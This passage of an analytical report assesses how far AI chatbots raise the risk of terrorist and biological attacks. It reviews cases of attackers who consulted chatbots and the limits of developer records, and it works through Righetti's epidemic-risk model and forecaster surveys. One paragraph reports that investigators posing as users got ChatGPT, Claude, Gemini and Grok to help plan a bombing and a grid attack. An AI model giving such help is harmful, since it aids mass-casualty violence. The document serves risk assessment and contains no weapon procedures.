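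A quick defense may explain much of this. Many organizations installed the patches, the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, and Japanese banks went offline. Nobody can say how many attacks would have succeeded without these measures. The flaws were also harder to use than people had feared, because attackers generally had to tailor an attack to the particular server. The security company Trail of Bits said it had built an attack that worked on ordinary servers, but did not release it.

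The PHP case therefore gives some support to people who doubt that a new ability leads straight to disaster. Many people tried to break in, but most failed, and the best-documented success went to a well-prepared group. The case is less reassuring about biological weapons, because nobody can protect a population in a day, the way they can patch software. Far more people are also willing to hack than to kill, so the number of attempts is weak evidence of how many would use a deadlier ability.

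### Attackers who consulted chatbots

On January 1, 2025, an American soldier shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas as the fireworks and fuel inside it exploded. Seven other people had minor injuries. The local sheriff, Kevin McMahill, said it was the first U.S. case he knew of in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build such a device. Police released some of his questions to ChatGPT, which were about explosives and the laws on buying fireworks. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given the soldier information already available on the internet and had warned him against illegal activity.

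The chatbot may have saved him some searching, but neither statement shows that he needed its help. He served in the Army's special forces, so he had more relevant training than most people. He also left writings that called the explosion a "wake up call" rather than an attempt to kill as many people as possible.

Federal investigators said that the man who bombed the Palm Springs fertility clinic in May 2025, and who believed that life should not exist, had used an AI program to research explosives. They did not say that the bomb depended on anything the AI had told him. They accused another man, who shared some of his views, of sending him large amounts of bomb material and staying at his home for about two weeks, where the two experimented together. If that is right, the bomber had a human accomplice for work that a chatbot could not do.

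In late August a teenager in Montreal came under suspicion of planning a school attack, and police alleged that he had used AI in the possible planning, according to *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, from ICCT, a research center in The Hague. Such an allegation may refer to anything from a question about a building's opening hours to detailed help with a weapon, and these differ greatly in how much they would help an attacker.

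Chatbots do not reliably refuse to help plan attacks. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reports that federal investigators posing as ordinary users got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help them plan a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid. The investigators did not intend to carry out the plans, so their test shows that the safeguards failed but not that the plans would have worked.

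Tech Against Terrorism's count of more than 30 plots and attacks with AI help will almost certainly grow, partly for reasons unrelated to uplift. About an eighth of the world's population uses ChatGPT every week. If attackers were as likely as anyone else to use chatbots, and gained nothing from them, about an eighth of attackers would still be users. To show that AI makes attacks more likely or more deadly, researchers would have to compare attackers who used it with similar ones who did not, and there are too few cases to do that well.

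### What developers' records leave out

AI companies can see many more dangerous requests than the police can. OpenAI has estimated how common one rare kind of conversation is, reporting in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. No developer seems to have published a similar rate for people who want to commit mass murder. Anthropic described five cases of suspected biological misuse in September 2026, but these were examples it chose to publish, so dividing five by the number of Claude's users would not give a meaningful rate.

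Even a complete count of blocked requests would be hard to interpret, because it would mostly measure how strict the filter is. When Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%, the number of would-be killers among its users surely did not fall by the same proportion. The count would also include students, novelists, researchers and people testing the filter, and a single determined user might account for hundreds of requests.

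A company also rarely knows what happens after a refusal. If the user gives up, the refusal may have prevented an attack that nobody will ever hear about. A user may instead get the answer from another model or some other source, and the company will still record the refusal as a success. Attackers who ask only innocent-looking questions, or who successfully hide the purpose of a project, may not appear in the records at all.

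Police records have the opposite weakness. Investigators usually learn about a conversation with a chatbot after an attack, or after uncovering a plot and searching a phone. They will probably never hear about cases in which AI advice was so bad that a would-be attacker gave up, or in which a chatbot talked someone out of attacking.

Open-weight models leave the largest gap in the records, since a person can run one at home without any company seeing the conversation. Their lag behind closed models on hacking tasks has also shrunk since 2025, when AISI estimated it at six to ten months. People with the most to hide have the strongest reason to choose open-weight models. If they do, developers could report fewer dangerous requests each year while the actual number rose.

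## Expert estimates that combine number, skill and intent

Laboratory trials show how much skill AI gives beginners, and counts of past attackers give a rough idea of how many people would misuse it. The chance of a disaster also depends on how many people there are to teach, how long they keep trying and what happens if they succeed. A few researchers have tried to combine all of these factors in one calculation.

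### A model of one person starting an epidemic

The most detailed model comes from Righetti, who published it in 2025 through the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization. It covers individuals and groups of up to five, acting without direction from a terrorist organization or a state, who make a known virus in order to start an epidemic. He defines an epidemic as at least 10,000 deaths from a disease that spreads between people. The model multiplies six numbers:

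1. The number of people with a given level of education and enough money for equipment.
2. The share who could make the virus in a working laboratory (laboratory success).
3. The share of those who would also manage the practical side, such as avoiding the police (operational success).
4. The share who would spend at least a month trying in a given year (the radicalization rate).
5. The chance that a release causes an epidemic.
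6. The average number of deaths if it does.

The first five numbers give the yearly chance of an epidemic, and the sixth turns that into expected deaths per year.

The model divides people into three groups: about 150,000 with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 200 million others. Nobody has direct data on how many of them could make a virus. Some experts told Righetti that even a trained biologist would struggle with an unfamiliar virus, while others thought most beginners could succeed with online resources. One earlier estimate put highly skilled people's chance of success at 55% to 75%, but a survey he used implied about 11% for biologists with doctorates. As a rough check, he looked at how often surgeons and glider pilots make mistakes. He settled on 20% for the biologists and 1% for the people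 with bachelor's degrees.

He estimated the chance that a release causes an epidemic by multiplying a 40% chance that any known virus would be suitable, a 50% chance that the attacker picks such a virus, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The product is 16%, and he uses about 20%.

### The calculation before and after AI help

Righetti then imagines an AI system without safeguards that raises by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who can make a virus within three months. The system also helps them write a satisfactory plan of attack. The Active Site trial found no such effect from mid-2025 models.

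The table shows his assumptions, with an arrow where AI help changes them. The numbers of capable people and the chances of an epidemic come from multiplying his figures.

| | Biology doctorates | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
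| Capable people | 20,000 → 40,000 | 52,000 → 572,000 | 52,000 → 520,000 |
| Rate of trying, per million a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.12% → 0.24% | 0.03% → 0.69% | 0.01% → 0.21% |

For example, 11% of 20 million science graduates is 2.2 million, and 26% of those is 572,000. If 0.06 per million of them try each year, there would be 0.034 attempts a year, or about one every 29 years. If a fifth of these attempts cause an epidemic, the chance of such an epidemic is 0.69% a year.

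The combined yearly chance for all groups rises from 0.16% to 1.14%. Righetti reports 0.15% and 1.05%. He gets 89,000 capable people before AI help and 981,000 after, compared with about 124,000 and 1.13 million in the table. His figures are medians from 100,000 simulations in which every number varies within a range, and the median of a product can differ from the product of typical values. He also gives the third group's chance of laboratory success as 0.05% in one place and 0.1% in another.

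Before AI help, the biologists are fewer than one in a thousand of the people in the model but account for about three-quarters of the risk. The science graduates account for about two-thirds of the risk that AI adds. The number of capable people grows faster than the risk, because most of the newly capable belong to groups that the model assumes are less likely to try.

Greater skill explains only part of the increase, because the model also doubles the rate of attempts among people without a doctorate. Without that doubling, the yearly chance after AI help would be 0.69% instead of 1.14%. Nearly half of the added risk therefore depends on a guess about how people would respond to a better chance of success.

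A chance of 1% a year comes to about 10% over a decade, compared with 1.5% without AI help. But these are medians, and the range with AI help runs from 0.15% to 12.75% a year. If that range is roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, averaging across it gives a chance of about 2.6% a year and about 17% over a decade.

Righetti puts expected deaths at 2,000 a year before AI help and 14,000 after. In another scenario, AI also helps attackers find a new and more dangerous virus. The yearly chance of an epidemic then rises only slightly further, to 1.3%, but expected deaths reach 52,000 because the average epidemic is four times as deadly.

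### How long would attackers keep trying?

The figures for laboratory success already allow for people who give up. Righetti estimates that of those who try for a month, 32% are still trying after three months, 16% after six months, 8% after a year and 4% after two years. The share still trying roughly halves each time the length of the project doubles.

He drew on case histories of unconventional weapons plots and lone-actor attacks, on forecasts, and on comparisons with dieters and people who make New Year's resolutions. The case histories could mislead in either direction. Someone who gives up after a few weeks rarely leaves a record, which makes plotters look more persistent than they are. Other plots ended with an arrest, so nobody knows how long the plotters would have continued. His range for the share who last a year is therefore wide, from 2% to 30%.

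These estimates affect how much difference AI could make by saving attackers time. If half of attackers lose interest every two months, as assumed earlier, cutting a year's project to six months would let eight times as many finish. With Righetti's figures, the share who finish would only double, from 8% to 16%, because the people who last six months are mostly stubborn enough to last longer.

People who work longer are also more likely to succeed. In the survey Righetti used, the median respondent thought a science graduate would have a 0.8% chance of making the virus after three months of work, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. He calculates that people willing to work for at least six months would account for 85% of the successes, though only a small minority of those who start. An AI system that helped only these people would miss most would-be attackers. To raise the overall success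 rate much, a system would have to get beginners through the work within three to six months.

### Where the rates of trying come from

The attempt rates have the weakest support of any numbers in the model. Righetti compared several ways of estimating them. Past cases of people pursuing biological agents suggest about 0.01 attempts per million science graduates a year, and plots against American presidents suggest 0.1 per million people. Estimates based on extreme beliefs run from 0.00002 to 0.01, and he treats them as a lower limit. Some survey answers implied as many as 100 per million, so high that he suspected respondents had misread the question.

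He chose 0.03 for science graduates by judgment. That is about the geometric mean of the 0.01 from past cases and the 0.1 from presidential plots. But the 0.1 comes from his miscalculated rate for those plots, which should be about 0.0025. If he did use the geometric mean, the correct figure would have given him 0.005, a sixth of the rate he used.

The tenfold higher rate for biologists is also a judgment, and the model's reviewers disagreed about it. Four argued that people with technical degrees are less likely to become radicalized, for example because they tend to have better careers, and two argued the opposite. The four reviewers' argument is close to Amodei's view that the people most able to cause a pandemic seldom want to.

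If biologists try at the same rate as science graduates did before AI help, AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.05% to 0.92%. That multiplies the risk by 17, compared with seven in Righetti's version, although the final risk is slightly lower. So people who agree with Amodei about biologists should think that AI increases the risk by a larger factor, but not that the world with AI is more dangerous than Righetti estimates.

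### What a tenfold error would do

In a product, a tenfold change to any factor changes the result tenfold, so the factors whose estimates could be most wrong matter most. For science graduates, the top of Righetti's range is four times the bottom for the number of people, seven times for operational success, 40 times for laboratory success and 100 times for the rate of trying. The range for the number of deaths is equally wide, but that number doesn't affect the chance that an epidemic happens.

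The next table changes only the rates of trying and keeps everything else as it is after AI help. Two rows use rates from elsewhere. One is Righetti's appendix estimate of one in a billion people per year, doubled for people without doctorates as in his scenario. The other is the rate at which airline pilots seem to crash on purpose, applied to all three groups without doubling. For pilots, the table uses about 0.7 per million a year, based on six crashes among an average of 200,000 pilots from 1982 through 2025. In the same appendix, Righetti assumes more pilots over a longer period and gets about half that rate, which would make the yearly chance about 7%.

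| Rate of trying | Yearly chance of an epidemic | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion, from the appendix | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| A tenth of the model's rates | 0.1% | 1% |
| The model's rates | 1.1% | 11% |
| Ten times the model's rates | 11% | 68% |
| The pilot rate (0.7 per million) | 15% | 80% |

The pilot rate is almost certainly too high for a project that takes months. The appendix rate is harder to dismiss because it is Righetti's own estimate for an average person. At that rate, the yearly chance with AI help is lower than the 0.16% that the model's main rates give without AI help. Choosing between the two rates changes the answer about 25-fold, while AI help changes it sevenfold.

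Righetti ran a similar test on science graduates alone. Raising their laboratory success rate to 10% leaves total expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising the rate at which they try to one per million leaves the total below 33,000. Making both changes raises it above 100,000. If AI makes the work easier and also makes more people want to try, a forecast that considers only one of these changes will be much too low.

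### What other forecasters expect

Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed Righetti's model and gave their own numbers. Their median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% without AI help (range 0.01% to 1%) to 0.6% with it (range 0.1% to 3.3%). The specialists expected AI to make far fewer people capable, about 350,000 instead of 981,000.

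The medians are close to his, but the reviewers had read a draft of his reasoning before they answered, and he acknowledges that this may have anchored them. The individual answers also differed much more than the medians suggest, and for some factors one reviewer's range did not overlap with another's.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a larger survey on a broader question. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert gave 0.3%, according to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, an overview of the results. This rose to 1.5% if AI reached certain levels of performance, such as matching a team of expert virologists at troubleshooting experiments. With safeguards in place, the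 estimates fell back to near their original level.

Respondents generally expected AI to reach those levels no earlier than 2030, but it had already reached some of them by the time the survey came out. By contrast, when Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of the Active Site laboratory trial, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most expected AI to help the beginners far more than it did. Virologists were the furthest off, with a median forecast that 40% of the volunteers with AI would complete the core tasks. Superforecasters predicted 16%, and the actual figure was about 5%.

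The same forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage in 2028. The median was 0.3%, but a quarter gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more. After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 made no change and nine raised them, which brought the median down to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters what their estimates would be if a later trial found that 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and the median rose to 0.7%. The forecasters evidently thought a fivefold gain in laboratory skill would only about double the risk, presumably because other obstacles would remain.

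| Estimate | Event | Without a large AI effect | With a large AI effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Deliberate epidemic, lone actor, 10,000 deaths | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| His 11 reviewers | The same | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | Any human-caused epidemic, 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Parry and colleagues, median forecaster | Any human-caused outbreak, 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% | 0.7% |

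These four estimates are surprisingly similar, given that they describe different events. The last two include laboratory accidents as well as attacks by groups and governments, which should make them higher than the first two, but they also require ten times as many deaths, which should make them lower. The estimates are also not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were. Righetti used answers from the survey of 46 experts in his model, and the institute behind that survey recommended his superforecasters.

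### Amateurs, experts and governments

Righetti's model leaves out governments and large groups, so he calls it a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI. Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson compared weak and powerful actors in *Who Should We Fear More* (2020). In their model, anyone who wants to release a pathogen must complete a series of steps. More powerful actors are more likely to complete each step, but weak actors are far more common.

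They found that if a release happened, a powerful actor would probably be responsible, even though weaker actors are more numerous. To see why, suppose that 1,000 amateurs each have a 10% chance of completing any step, one government program has a 90% chance, and all of them want to try. With five steps, the expected number of amateurs who finish is 0.01, and the program has a 59% chance of finishing. With two steps, the expected number of amateurs rises to ten, and the program's chance rises to 81%. Having fewer steps helps the amateurs much more, so they replace the government as the most likely source of a release.

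Sandberg and Nelson also found that when some steps are harder than others, the hardest step does the most to limit who succeeds. An AI system that made all the easy steps easier might therefore change little, while one that removed the hardest step could quickly make amateurs the main danger. Similarly, in Righetti's results, the biologists account for most of the risk before AI help and the science graduates account for most of it afterward.

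But the biologists' early lead depends heavily on his assumption that they are ten times as likely to try. If they tried at the same rate as science graduates, they would account for less than a quarter of the risk before AI help. Sandberg and Nelson's model starts with an actor who already intends to cause a release, so it can't show which actors have that intent. A government with an excellent laboratory, for example, may not want to start an epidemic that would reach its own people.

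### The case against such numbers

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a skeptical paper from December 2024, calls for more precise accounts of how AI would lead to physical harm and for realistic experiments with proper controls, rather than for better guesses. It advises policymakers not to rely on assessments that lack theoretical validity or rigorous methods, and to pay more attention to AI built for biology than to all general-purpose models. The Active Site trial has since provided roughly the kind of experiment the paper called for. Righetti's model is precise about who attacks and how many steps they face, but that can't make up for missing data on how many people would try.

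Forecasts of rare disasters are also very hard to check. Ten years without an epidemic would barely help distinguish a forecast of 1% a year from one of 0.1%, because such a decade has a 90% chance at the higher rate and a 99% chance at the lower. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose answers were soon known, and their skill may not carry over to rare disasters.

A median can also hide disagreement. Righetti found two clusters in survey answers on whether a virus design capable of causing an epidemic already exists, with some people nearly certain that it does and others very doubtful. The median of such answers may be a number that hardly anyone believes, so he gave them little weight. One of his reviewers complained of a more basic difficulty with multiplying so many guesses: "I lose track of what I think as I work through".

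The strongest argument for doing the calculation anyway is that people who refuse to give numbers still have to decide how strict the safeguards should be. A company that releases an AI model has in effect judged the danger acceptable. Writing the assumptions down lets critics find mistakes, such as the one about presidential plots, and see how much each one matters. Righetti published an interactive version of the calculation that lets readers enter their own numbers. He thinks public research is unlikely to make estimates of the rate of trying much more precise, but that government agencies with private information might do better.

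A company or regulator could rely on the result without remembering the assumptions behind it. Righetti values the 12,000 additional expected deaths a year at about $100 billion, and concludes that an AI system like the one in his scenario would meet OpenAI's definition of "severe harm", which includes the death or grave injury of thousands of people. With the rate from his appendix, the total after AI help would be roughly 500 expected deaths a year, and the same comparison would put the system below that threshold.
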